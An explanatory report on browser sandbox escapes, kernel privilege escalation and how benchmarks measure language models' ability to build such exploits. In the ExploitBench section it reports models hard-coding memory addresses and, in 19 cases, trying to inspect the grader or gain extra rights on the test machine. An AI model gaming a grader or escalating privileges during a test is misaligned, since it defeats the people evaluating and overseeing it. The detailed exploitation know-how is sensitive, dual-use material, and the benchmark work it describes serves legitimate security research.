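# Browser Sandbox Escape and Privilege Escalation to Root by AI Models

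## What are a sandbox escape and a privilege escalation?

A sandbox escape is an attack in which code running inside a restricted environment gains abilities outside it. A privilege escalation is an attack in which someone with limited rights on a computer gains higher ones, usually full control. The most familiar sandbox is the one a browser puts around a web page. Browsers constantly download and run programs written by strangers, and the sandbox keeps malicious ones away from the rest of the machine. The most familiar privilege boundary separates ordinary accounts from the administrator account, which is called root on Unix-like systems such as Linux, macOS and FreeBSD.

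For a long time, only a few specialists crossed either boundary. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that one of the company's language models could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user directed it to. Such claims are easy to misread because words like "sandbox" and "zero-day" can refer to more than one thing, and a result that sounds like control of a whole computer may still be two barriers away from it.

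### Processes, the kernel and root

A process is a running program. Each process has its own region of memory, which other processes normally cannot access. On older systems, applications and the operating system shared the same memory, so an error in any program could crash the whole machine, according to a 2024 post by the developers of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser.

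The kernel is the core of the operating system and runs with full control of the hardware. To open a file, send data over the network or start another process, a process must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call. The kernel then checks what the account running the process is allowed to do. A process started by an ordinary user can read and change that user's own files, but it cannot change the system's software or read another user's private documents. Processes running as root are exempt from these checks. According to the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*, such privileged processes "bypass all kernel permission checks".

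Root is an account and the kernel is code, but whoever controls one can usually gain control of the other. Root can normally load new code into the kernel. Someone who can write to the kernel's memory can change its record of which rights a process holds, and so give a process root's rights.

### Flaws, exploits and chains

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do something its makers never intended. Publicly known flaws have catalogue numbers that begin with CVE, for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw to give an attacker an ability they should not have. Many flaws never lead to an exploit, since a mistake that crashes a program does not necessarily let an attacker control it.

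Dangerous flaws in browsers and kernels are often memory errors, in which a program writes past the end of the space it set aside or keeps using memory after giving it up. The first step of an exploit usually gives the attacker only a primitive, a partial but repeatable ability such as reading memory that should be off limits. Carlini and colleagues use Linux to explain why one primitive is seldom enough. Linux loads its kernel at a random place in memory, so an attacker who can write anywhere still does not know what they are overwriting. This random placement is a mitigation, a defence that makes a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. If a second flaw lets the attacker read kernel memory, they can work out where things are and choose what to overwrite. An exploit chain combines several flaws so that each one gets past the barrier that stopped the previous one.

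A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. An N-day is a flaw that is public or already fixed but survives on machines that have not updated. Definitions of "zero-day" vary, which affects the numbers. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly review of zero-day attacks, counts a flaw only if attackers used it before a patch was public, and reports 90 for 2025. Anthropic's researchers use the word for any previously undiscovered flaw, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Google's count therefore excludes flaws that a model finds in a laboratory and the maker fixes before anyone exploits them, although Anthropic would call them zero-days.

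### The layers of a browser

Chrome is a convenient example because many other browsers, including Microsoft Edge, also build on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. An attacker using a hostile page starts at the innermost layer and has to work outwards.

The browser first passes the page's script to the JavaScript engine, V8, which translates it into machine code as it runs. Normally, a script can change its own page and exchange data with its own site. It cannot read the computer's files at will, and the browser generally stops it from reading other sites' contents. An attacker who finds a flaw in the engine can corrupt the memory where the engine keeps the script's data. V8's developers report that every Chrome exploit caught in real use between 2021 and 2023 began with memory corruption in the process that handles web pages, and that 60% of them used a flaw in V8.

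The V8 sandbox confines that kind of damage. It is a one-terabyte region of memory addresses inside the process that holds the script's objects. An attacker could alter an ordinary memory address stored there to point anywhere, so V8 instead stores distances from the start of the region, or entry numbers in a table outside it. The designers assume that an attacker can rewrite everything inside the region. According to V8's current documentation, they also assume that the attacker can read memory outside it, so the sandbox is meant only to prevent harmful writes there. An attacker who controls the memory inside the sandbox still needs another flaw, called a V8 sandbox bypass, to run machine code of their choosing. In 2024, the developers described Chrome 123 as a sort of "beta" release for the sandbox.

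With a bypass, the attacker runs their own machine code in the renderer process, the confined process that handles a page's content and scripts. Chromium's developers call this a compromised renderer. The attacker is no longer limited to what JavaScript allows and can send forged messages to the rest of the browser. They should still be unable to reach other websites' data, because Chrome puts different sites into different renderer processes, and more privileged parts of the browser check which site a renderer may act for. According to Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers*, a compromised renderer should be unable to read another site's cookies or passwords, fake the address bar, or turn on the microphone without the user's consent. The developers acknowledge gaps, including on Android, where resources are tighter and only some sites get their own process, mainly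 those where the user has typed a password.

The process sandbox is a set of operating-system restrictions on the whole renderer that protects the rest of the computer. Chromium's *Sandbox FAQ* states that a sandboxed process can freely use only processor time and memory. It cannot write to the disk or open windows, so a hostile page cannot install anything that lasts or steal the user's documents. The Windows version relies on protections already built into the operating system. According to Chromium's design document, *Sandbox*, Chrome gives each renderer an access token with so few rights that Windows lets the renderer access almost nothing, and separately blocks it from using the clipboard or starting other processes.

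A renderer under these restrictions relies on the browser process, which runs with the user's ordinary rights, to act on its behalf. The renderer sends it requests over inter-process communication, the channel through which processes exchange messages, and the browser process checks that each request is allowed before carrying it out. Chromium's developers expect a message channel to be easier to get right than a whole browser engine. Firefox has the same arrangement, with a content process for the page and a more privileged parent process.

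An escape from the process sandbox starts in a compromised renderer and ends outside these restrictions. Some escapes exploit a mistake in how the browser process, or a helper such as the process that drives the graphics chip, handles a request. Others attack the operating system directly, and Chromium's developers acknowledge that the sandbox cannot protect against flaws in the kernel. In Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, an engineering post from May 2026, Firefox's developers likewise explain that each of their escape reports assumes a separate flaw has already given the attacker control of the content process. A complete attack on the browser needs both that flaw and the escape.

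An attacker who reaches the browser process has the user's own rights, so they can read the user's files and write new ones. Chromium's *Severity guidelines* reserve the top rating, critical, for that outcome. An escape on its own gets the next rating down, high, because it requires a compromised renderer. Even in the browser process, the attacker lacks root, because the kernel still checks their requests as it would the user's.

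A report that somebody "escaped the sandbox", without saying which one, is therefore ambiguous. The attacker may have bypassed only the V8 sandbox and still be confined to the renderer, or may have escaped the process sandbox and gained access to the user's machine.

### From an ordinary account to root

Local privilege escalation means going from an ordinary account or process on a machine to higher rights, usually root. It is called "local" because the attacker can already run programs on the machine, perhaps as a legitimate user or through a stolen password or an earlier exploit. MITRE, an American non-profit whose catalogue of attack techniques is widely used by defenders, lists system weaknesses, misconfigurations and vulnerabilities as the usual means of escalation. When judging what an AI model has done, the important distinction is whether it misused a badly configured system or exploited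 a flaw in the system's software.

Unix-like systems need a controlled way for ordinary users to do administrative tasks. A program file can be marked setuid, which makes it run with its owner's rights no matter who starts it, and the owner is often root. A tool called sudo lets chosen users run chosen commands as root. Both can work as designed and still be misconfigured. If an administrator marks the wrong program setuid or writes too broad a sudo rule, an attacker mainly has to notice the mistake to gain extra rights.

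Exploitation instead uses a flaw in the kernel or another program with high rights, and the flaw is present on every machine that runs the affected version. The attacker has to build an exploit that works against the system's mitigations. MITRE's *Exploitation for Privilege Escalation* describes this as a step an attacker may need when a machine is properly configured, which limits the other routes. A model that reaches root through a flaw in a well-defended kernel has done a specialist's work, whereas a competent system administrator could get there through a careless sudo rule.

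An attacker can sometimes gain root remotely, without first gaining lower privileges on the machine and escalating them. Some network services run inside the kernel, and a flaw in one of them can give an outsider root directly. CVE-2026-4747, a 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic's model found, is in a file-sharing server of this type. Carlini and colleagues report that it let anyone who could reach the server over the network gain root without logging in.

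Charrier and colleagues analysed a two-stage attack on SonicWall's remote-access appliances. The remote part of the exploit gave the attacker control of the limited account that runs the appliance's management website. The attacker then gained root through a separate zero-day in a service that accepts connections only from the appliance itself, so an outsider can't reach it without first running code on the device.

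### From a web page to the kernel

Sandbox escape and privilege escalation work in the same way. In both, less trusted code must be able to send requests to more trusted code, and the attacker looks for a request that the trusted code handles wrongly. In a browser, the renderer sends requests to the browser process, and in an operating system, an ordinary program sends them to the kernel. V8's developers compare their sandbox to the split between user programs and the kernel. An attacker can also use the two in sequence, because escaping into the browser process lets the attacker run code with an ordinary user's rights, which is where local privilege escalation starts.

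Attackers combine sandbox escapes with privilege escalations. Charrier and colleagues describe one chain from real attacks that combined flaws in Chrome's renderer, a graphics chip's software and the Linux kernel. Other chains skip a stage. CVE-2025-48543, an Android flaw from 2025, let attackers go directly from a compromised renderer to a system service with system-level rights. If a renderer can reach a faulty part of the kernel, a single exploit can be both a sandbox escape and a privilege escalation. The two overlapped widely in 2025, when every browser escape that Google's analysts examined went through a component of a particular operating system or piece of hardware, and none was generic to the browser's sandbox.

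In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview found the flaws and built the browser part of an exploit chain by itself. The company's researchers then worked with it to complete the chain by adding a sandbox escape and a local privilege escalation. The resulting web page let its owner write directly to the kernel of a visitor's operating system.

Attackers can also escape from containers and virtual machines, which cloud companies use to run different customers' software on the same hardware. A container is a group of processes that has a private view of files and the network but shares the host machine's kernel. A virtual machine imitates an entire computer, including its kernel, under the control of a program called a hypervisor. A kernel flaw can be enough to escape a container, while escaping a virtual machine may take a flaw in the hypervisor. MITRE's *Escape to Host* covers both kinds of escape.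 Carlini and colleagues report a flaw in one hypervisor that let a hostile virtual machine write to the host's memory, though Mythos Preview failed to turn it into a working exploit.

### Two browser flaws of March 2025

In mid-March 2025 Kaspersky, a Russian security company, detected a wave of infections by unknown malware. The victims had received emails inviting them to the Primakov Readings, a scientific and expert forum. Each email contained a personalised link that worked only for a short time, and opening it in Chrome was enough to infect the victim. Kaspersky named the campaign Operation ForumTroll and concluded that a state-sponsored group was behind it and that its purpose was espionage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chrome Zero-Day Actively Exploited in Attacks by Mem3nt0 mori* later reported that the targets were mainly organisations in Russia and Belarus, including universities and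 government agencies. Investigators also linked the tools to Memento Labs, an Italian spyware company.

The attack used at least two exploits. The first apparently ran the attackers' code in the renderer. Kaspersky did not obtain it, because that would have meant waiting for new attacks and leaving users exposed. The second escaped the sandbox through CVE-2025-2783, a flaw in how Chrome's processes pass messages on Windows. Windows gives a process a reference, called a "handle", for each object the process may use. Chrome failed to check certain special handles properly, so a compromised renderer could obtain handles that should have stayed with more privileged processes. The attackers then ran code in the browser process. The exploit baffled Kaspersky's researchers at first because it did nothing obviously forbidden, yet got past the sandbox, in their words, "as if it didn't even exist".

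Google fixed the flaw on 25 March 2025. Kaspersky noted that this fix blocked the entire chain, although the first-stage exploit was still unknown. Without the escape, attackers who controlled a renderer were still confined to it.

After learning of the Chrome flaw, Firefox's developers checked their own message-passing code and found a similar pattern. A compromised child process could cause the parent process to return an "unintentionally powerful handle" (Mozilla, 2025), which let the child process escape the sandbox. The flaw, CVE-2025-2857, affected Firefox only on Windows. Mozilla rated it critical and announced the fix on 27 March, two days after Google's. Mozilla's notice mentions exploitation in real attacks, but only of the Chrome flaw. Help Net Security's *Critical Firefox, Tor Browser sandbox escape flaw fixed (CVE-2025-2857)* reported no sign that anyone had exploited the Firefox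 flaw. The makers of Tor Browser, which is based on Firefox, also released an emergency update for Windows users.

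## Why were these tasks so hard to automate?

Computers have long been good at finding software flaws but poor at exploiting them. Most automatic searching relies on fuzzers, which feed a program random inputs and record which ones make it misbehave. Syzkaller, a fuzzer for the Linux kernel, found more than 3,700 bugs in three years, according to *SoK* (Kurmus, Mambretti and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to automate attacks on kernels. *SoK* describes finding bugs as cheap and fast, but turning a bug into an exploit as expensive because it takes a great deal of skilled labour.

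*The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes running Mayhem, a tool built at Carnegie Mellon University, on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux. Mayhem caused 2.6 million crashes from 13,875 new bugs, but it produced only 250 exploits that would give an attacker a command shell, or about one for every 55 bugs. Most of the programs it tested are far smaller than a browser or a kernel.

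### From a crash to control

An attacker first has to find an input that reaches the faulty code in the state that triggers the flaw. This requires working backwards from a line of code to the inputs that reach it. In a kernel, the input is usually a sequence of system calls, each of which depends on the ones before it.

A crash shows only that something went wrong, usually with a value or an address that the attacker didn't choose. To turn it into a dependable exploit primitive, the attacker has to work out exactly what the flaw allows, which varies widely even among memory errors of the same type. *KOOBE*, a 2020 paper by Chen, Zou and colleagues on kernel flaws that write past the end of a memory block, mentions one flaw that can overwrite only a single byte and another that can overwrite more bytes but only with a fixed value. The first report of a flaw can also understate what an attacker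 can do with it. Syzkaller classified one Linux flaw from 2024 as an illegal read because its error checker reports only the first bad access, but Carlini and colleagues point out that the same mistake also let an attacker change kernel memory.

The attacker then has to learn where things are in memory. Kurmus and colleagues note that if this takes a second flaw, the attacker may have to find, trigger, understand and exploit that flaw too.

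With a primitive and an address, the attacker can try to redirect execution to instructions they have chosen. They need to find something in memory that the program will later act on, that the primitive can reach, and that still works after the change. Chen and colleagues counted 2,615 types of kernel data structure that contain something worth overwriting. Most are useless for any given flaw, because the valuable part is in the wrong place or the attacker cannot write a suitable value there.

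An attacker who controls one process must then gain control of something more privileged, which can mean starting over on different software. Someone who has taken over a renderer by studying a JavaScript compiler next has to study the messages that the browser process accepts, or the kernel. *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) compares exploitation to a ladder on which each step "demands different reasoning and different technical skill", and turns that ladder into a graded test for language models.

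### What each mitigation denies an attacker

The table lists six of the main mitigations that make particular stages harder. The heap is the pool of memory that a program draws on as it runs.

| Mitigation | What it denies the attacker | What the attacker can still try |
|---|---|---|
| Address randomisation | Knowing where code and data are in memory | Finding a leak that reveals an address |
| Non-executable memory | Writing new instructions into memory and running them | Reusing instructions that the program already contains, in a different order |
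| Control-flow integrity | Sending execution to places where the program would never normally go | Changing data, such as the record of a process's rights, without redirecting execution |
| Heap isolation | Using an error in one kind of object to corrupt another kind, because the two are in separate areas | Getting memory to move from one area to another, or attacking objects in the same area |
| System-call filtering | Reaching parts of the kernel that the process doesn't need, along with any flaws there | Exploiting flaws in the system calls that remain available |
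| Mandatory access control | Using files and services outside a system-wide policy, even if the user's own permissions would allow it | Exploiting a permitted service, or the kernel that enforces the policy |

The mitigations are strongest in combination. Non-executable memory pushes attackers towards reusing existing code, but address randomisation hides where that code is. Control-flow integrity in the kernel then blocks most code reuse, so attackers have to turn to methods that change only data, as Kurmus and colleagues note. System-call filtering keeps an attacker from reaching a flaw at all. On Linux, seccomp does this filtering, while SELinux and AppArmor provide mandatory access control.

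A mitigation also has to be active at the point of attack. The FreeBSD flaw that gave Mythos Preview root access over the network was an overflow that compilers normally guard against with a check value. Carlini and colleagues found that the compiler had left the check out of the faulty function because FreeBSD's setting protects only functions that contain certain types of data. FreeBSD also loads its kernel at the same address every time, so the exploit did not need to leak that address. They write that they might have judged the flaw unexploitable if they had read only the source code.

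### Hard barriers and friction

Carlini and colleagues argue that some mitigations mainly make exploitation tedious, and that models running at large scale get through tedious steps quickly. They expect these mitigations to become considerably weaker, and contrast them with "hard barriers" such as non-executable memory and KASLR, the Linux kernel's version of address randomisation.

One way to tell whether a defense is a hard barrier is to ask whether an attacker could get through it with patience alone. Non-executable memory is a hard barrier because the processor will not run instructions from memory marked as data, however often the attacker tries. The attacker can go around it by reusing existing code, but the rule itself still holds.

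KASLR is a weaker case because it depends on a secret. Cook's *Linux Kernel Self-Protection* (2017) divides kernel defences into deterministic ones and probabilistic ones, which work only while the attacker doesn't know some fact about the system. Cook considers probabilistic defences generally weaker because a leak can defeat them, but still useful in practice. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Self-Protection* assumes a worst case in which an ordinary local user can read and write anywhere in the kernel's memory. KASLR does little against such an attacker because it only hides addresses.

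Local attackers have several ways to learn the kernel's secret addresses. Mythos Preview found one that involved no memory error, because the kernel gave ordinary programs one of its own addresses by design. *From KernelSnitch to Practical msg_msg/pipe_buffer Heap KASLR Leaks* describes a way for a local program to learn where the kernel keeps certain objects, tested on nine systems that included laptops, a Raspberry Pi and a Pixel phone. *Defeating KASLR by Doing Nothing at All* (2025), from Google's Project Zero team of vulnerability researchers, reports that Linux on 64-bit Arm processors, the type in most phones, no longer randomises the address of the region through which the kernel reaches physical memory, so attackers don't need to discover it. The randomisation had stopped working in practice some time before the kernel's developers removed it.

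A remote attacker has far fewer chances to observe the system. Jurczyk (2020), also of Project Zero, examined the randomisation that protects the Messages app on Android 10. The randomisation moved every region of the app's memory after each restart but kept the regions close together, so one leaked address would narrow down the others considerably. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview found many Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but failed to exploit any of them remotely, even after several thousand scans. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to Linux's layered defences as a whole, so the result doesn't show how much KASLR contributed.

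KASLR is therefore close to a hard barrier against an attacker who cannot run code on the machine. In local privilege escalation, the attacker already can, so KASLR mostly just requires finding one more flaw. This gets easier as models get better at finding flaws, so in this setting KASLR is closer to friction than Anthropic's classification implies.

### Why fuzzers stop at the crash

Modern fuzzers record which parts of the program each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach new code, and make further changes to those. An add-on called a sanitizer reports most invalid memory accesses. Fuzzers therefore have two clear signals to follow, new code and invalid memory accesses, but most steps in an exploit chain produce neither.

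Chen and colleagues give the example of CVE-2018-5703, a Linux flaw that makes the kernel write eight bytes in the wrong place. At first the bytes seem to have a fixed and useless value. An attacker can choose the value, but only by combining at least three particular system calls, each of which sets a different part of it. A fuzzer tends to try the calls one at a time. Once it has tried all three separately, combining them reaches no new code, so it discards the combination an attacker needs.

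The KOOBE system adds a third signal by also keeping inputs that change what the flaw can overwrite. For four flaws where the original crash was not enough to build an exploit from, KOOBE took an average of 8 to 194 minutes, depending on the flaw, to find a usable input. The standard version of Syzkaller found no usable input for any of the four in 12 hours.

Logic errors are harder still, because the program does nothing that a tool could recognise as forbidden. It runs as written, but the code doesn't enforce a rule its developers intended, so detecting the error requires knowing what the code is for. The Chrome sandbox escape in Operation ForumTroll puzzled Kaspersky's researchers for a similar reason. Carlini and colleagues add that logic errors are harder to confirm. A sanitizer can verify a memory error almost perfectly, but no comparable tool exists for a login check that lets the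 wrong person in.

Fuzzers can also miss memory errors that only a very unlikely input triggers. Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that appears only when a single frame is divided into 65,536 slices, while ordinary videos use a handful. The flaw had been there for 16 years, although FFmpeg is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world.

The crashes that fuzzers find still need sorting. Syzkaller runs with administrator rights to test as much of the kernel as possible, so it also reports bugs that an ordinary user could never reach.

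### Races, crashes and moving memory

Some flaws, called race conditions, appear only when two operations overlap in a particular way. An attacker has to make the overlap happen, often within a very short period, and the same program may fail many times before it succeeds. Chen and colleagues triggered one such flaw only after about 150 attempts. The attacker also learns little from a failed attempt, because the idea may have been wrong or the timing unlucky.

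A stray write in the kernel may crash the whole machine, ending the attack and possibly alerting the owner. After the restart, KASLR moves the kernel to a new random location, so any addresses the attacker had learned are out of date. An attacker can restart and try again in a laboratory, but may have only one chance on a victim's computer. Exploits therefore need to disturb as little as possible. KOOBE, for example, prioritizes solutions that overwrite the fewest bytes, to avoid damaging data that the system depends on.

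Attackers also need the right objects to be next to each other in memory. The Linux kernel's memory allocator follows fixed rules, and Chen and colleagues think an attacker can almost always arrange a suitable layout in advance. The arrangement is still delicate, since one system call may create several objects when the attacker wants only one. Browsers are less predictable because their JavaScript engines generate machine code while a page runs, which keeps changing what is in memory. They also have extra defences around that code. Carlini and colleagues consider it "meaningfully more difficult" to get from a memory error to running code in a browser than in a kernel.

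### The arithmetic of a four-stage exploit

A calculation shows why checking partial progress matters so much. Suppose an exploit has four stages, and each attempt at a stage has a one in ten chance of success. Each stage then takes ten tries on average.

If the attacker can check each stage separately and keep what works, the four averages add up:

4 × 10 = 40 tries

If the only check comes at the end, all four stages must work in the same try. The chance of that is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 10,000, so the attacker needs 10,000 tries on average.

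A search that can detect a crash but none of the later stages falls between the fully checked and unchecked searches. It takes 10 tries to get the crash and another 1,000 to get the other three stages right together, or 1,010 in total. A fifth stage would add ten tries to the fully checked search and multiply the number of tries in the unchecked search by ten.

Chen and colleagues designed KOOBE around this kind of saving. A kernel exploit consists of many system calls, so they could break it into smaller goals and work on each separately, which they call "divide-and-conquer".

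The calculation assumes that every stage is possible, but some flaws can't be exploited however many times an attacker tries. One flaw in the KOOBE tests always wrote so far from its target that the kernel crashed immediately. The calculation also treats the stages as independent, but a weak primitive limits the choices at later stages, and an attacker who gets stuck may have to go back and look for a better primitive.

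Somebody also has to identify the stages and build a check for each. A crash is obvious without special preparation, but confirming that an exploit can read any address in memory takes a purpose-built test and a copy of the target to run it on. One attempt might take a second, and another might require days of reading code.

Checking the stages separately greatly reduces the number of tries needed to develop the exploit, to 40 in this example. But all four stages must still work in sequence when the attacker uses the exploit on a real target. If each stage works nine times in ten, the whole exploit works about 66% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 0.66.

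### Automatic exploit generation before language models

Researchers began by generating exploits for small, ordinary programs. One of their main methods was symbolic execution, in which a tool treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out which values would make the program take each path. This is precise, but the number of paths grows very quickly with the size of the program.

The best-known test came in August 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven systems competed for more than eight hours without human help. Each had to find flaws in programs it had never seen, fix them, and exploit the same flaws in its opponents' copies. Mayhem won, and DARPA (2016) awarded its developer, ForAllSecure, $2 million. According to Brumley, a co-founder of the company, fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's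 bugs and symbolic execution found the rest. Often, symbolic execution reached a promising part of the code and the fuzzer then found the flaw there.

DARPA had made the environment much simpler than a real computer. *What is DECREE?* (2016), by LegitBS, the organisers of the hacking contest at the DEF CON conference, explains that programs in the challenge could make far fewer kinds of system call than usual and couldn't open files. A program given the same input always executed the same instructions and made the same memory accesses. The systems therefore didn't have to deal with races or an unpredictable memory layout, two of the main difficulties in attacking browsers and kernels.

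Mayhem then entered the DEF CON contest against human teams and finished last of 15, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555, although it was ahead of some teams on two of the three days. A hacker known as Loki, from the third-placed team, had won $145,000 at another contest that year by exploiting Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Apple's Safari. Brumley compares that sum with the $21 that each of Mayhem's Debian exploits had cost, but Loki was attacking far better defended software. Brumley thought that people had the advantage in abstraction, intuition and creativity, while a machine would look only for the kinds of flaw it had been programmed to find.

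Later research systems targeted the Linux kernel but automated only part of the work. *FUZE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) dealt with use-after-free flaws, in which the kernel keeps using memory it has already freed. It needed a program that already crashed the kernel through such a flaw. It tried adding other system calls at the vulnerable moment to make the kernel fail in different ways, then used symbolic execution to identify which failures an attacker could use. With its help, the researchers produced working exploits for 10 of 15 known flaws, including five for which no public exploit could bypass the same processor protection.

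Wu and colleagues described FUZE as an aid for security analysts, not a tool for fully automating exploitation. They turned off address randomisation in their tests, partly because other researchers had already published many ways to defeat it.

KOOBE targeted flaws that write past the end of a memory block. It also started from a program that triggered the flaw, and it suggested ways to exploit 11 of 17 flaws. The researchers used these suggestions to build working exploits for all 11, although only five of the 17 flaws had public exploits at the time. The exploits took control of what the kernel would run next, but the researchers left other tools to defeat address randomisation and complete the attack. In one case, KOOBE found suitable targets in memory, but the researchers could not complete the exploit because they did not know how to make the kernel create and use those objects.

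Progress after that was uneven. In the survey by Kurmus and colleagues, 20 papers contributed to finding kernel flaws automatically, while only four contributed to assembling a final exploit. They found that no system had yet automated exploiting race conditions. FUZE and KOOBE could handle some flaws caused by races, but only because they started from programs that already triggered those flaws. One obstacle was that a widely used symbolic execution tool could not model more than one processor at a time.

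Most of the tools also relied on templates and on details of particular kernel versions, so adapting them to another version took a lot of work. Their code bases were largely incompatible, which made it hard to connect tools for successive stages. In *PRIMSYNTH*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to a gap between general exploitation strategies and the exact operations needed to carry them out. They write that much of the knowledge that fills this gap "resides only in the minds of human experts".

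## How is a model's skill at these tasks measured?

Researchers usually test a model on flaws that the software's maker has already fixed, because those flaws are known to be real and a working exploit endangers few people. Tests differ mainly in what the model has to achieve.

### Crash tests and prizes

Many tests of language models stop once the model has caused a crash, as fuzzers do. CyberGym, a benchmark from 2025, gives a model a program's source code and a description of a flaw, and asks for an input that triggers the flaw. According to Lee and Brumley, it covers 1,507 flaws in 188 projects, and the best score in the original paper was 20%. In 2026, Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* listed scores of 81.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar task with known Linux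 kernel flaws. Lee and Brumley report that the models in that study crashed the kernel with 56% of the flaws, and that a language model judged whether they had succeeded.

Such scores are weak evidence of a model's ability to carry out attacks. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that CyberGym's researchers sorted 759 raw crashes by hand and confirmed only nine zero-days. High scores also hide differences between models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview were nearly saturated, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

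The standard for Google's prizes is much higher. Its v8CTF programme pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of a given flaw against the version of V8 that Google has deployed, and N-days qualify. CTF stands for "capture the flag", a hacking contest in which players prove they have broken into a system by retrieving a secret, called the flag. A related programme, kernelCTF, collects exploits for the Linux kernel with detailed explanations of how they work.

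Winning a prize is good evidence that someone can exploit a flaw despite the defences in use. But prizes are awarded only for successes, so they don't show how often a model fails or how far it gets before failing. To measure that, researchers need to run every model on the same flaws under the same conditions, as they do in two benchmarks from May 2026, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

### ExploitBench: how far does a model get?

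ExploitBench uses 41 patched flaws in V8. The model receives the vulnerable source code, working builds, debugging tools, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, but not an input that triggers the flaw. The defences are those of an ordinary V8 release, including address randomisation and the V8 sandbox.

Each run lasts up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning plus one tool use. Lee and Brumley ran each model three times on each flaw and counted everything it achieved in any of the three runs.

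Exploitation is divided into 16 capabilities, grouped in five tiers, with tier 1 the highest. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which three of the models reached each tier. It splits tier 1 in two because redirecting a program and running code in it are separate achievements.

| Tier | What the model has to do | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reach the code that the patch changed | 41 | 41 | 40 |
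| 4 | Trigger the flaw, for example by crashing the vulnerable version but not the fixed one | 37 | 27 | 23 |
| 3 | Gain a primitive inside the V8 sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 |
| 2 | Gain a primitive that works outside the V8 sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | Redirect the program's execution | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Run code of its choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A program, rather than a person or language model, decides whether an attempt counts. For the lower tiers, it runs the model's submission on vulnerable and fixed versions of V8 and compares the results. To test whether an exploit can read memory, the grader hides a random number at a random place in memory and checks whether the exploit returns it. To show code execution, the exploit has to set a random label that the operating system keeps for the process, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do. The grader repeats these checks three times with different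 memory layouts, and the exploit must pass every time.

The repetition matters because models took shortcuts. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that contained a fixed memory address, which fails when the layout changes. In 19 other cases, a model tried to inspect the grader or gain extra rights on the test machine. None of these attempts earned credit.

The eight publicly available models fell into two groups. Four, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, could trigger some flaws but rarely or never built a primitive. The other four built primitives inside the V8 sandbox, but only GPT-5.5 escaped it, on two flaws. Mythos Preview, which was not public, ran code of its choosing on 18 flaws, so success was possible within 300 turns. The weaker models generally did not run out of turns, which suggests that a larger budget alone would not have got them much further.

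The public models' results depended more on the type of flaw than Mythos Preview's did. The public models did best on flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript, and worst on flaws in the compilers that turn JavaScript into machine code. These flaws make the compiler produce wrong code, often without a crash, and understanding them requires reasoning about several stages of compilation. Mythos Preview's 18 successes included both types.

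In a second set of runs, the software around the model reminded it to submit something if it had not done so for 50 turns, to consolidate its work near the end, and to continue if it stopped early. With these reminders, Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 16 flaws, two fewer than without them. Three of the 16 had not been exploited in the first set, so *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives a combined total of 21. This often-quoted figure pools six attempts per flaw. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself and passed the transcripts to the benchmark's creators for checking.

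### ExploitGym: how many flaws can a model exploit?

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is much larger and covers more kinds of software. It contains 898 patched flaws: 520 in ordinary user programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The patch is withheld by default, unlike in ExploitBench. The model has two hours and one attempt.

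To succeed, the model must run code with privileges it should not have and use them to retrieve a flag. In the user-program and V8 tasks, only a helper program that runs as root can read the flag. In the kernel tasks, the model works from a restricted process inside a virtual machine, and the flag is on a storage device that it can open only by escaping those restrictions and gaining real root privileges.

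Standard mitigations are off by default, but Wang and colleagues also turned them on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved. In V8 these were address randomisation and the V8 sandbox, and in the kernel they were KASLR and a limit on features that expose more kernel code to ordinary users.

| Model | Flags captured | Solved by the intended flaw | User programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Still solved with mitigations on |
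|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first two columns of numbers differ because models often got in through a flaw other than the one they were given. Software of this age usually contains several flaws, and some are easier to exploit. After a model captures a flag, a second AI agent reads the record of its work and decides whether it used the flaw it was given. Mythos Preview captured 69 flags without using that flaw, and GPT-5.5 captured 90.

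Wang and colleagues read some of these records. Usually, the model had found a more useful flaw near the assigned one and switched to it. Less often, it had concluded that the assigned flaw was unexploitable and searched for a new one, in a few cases by running a fuzzer.
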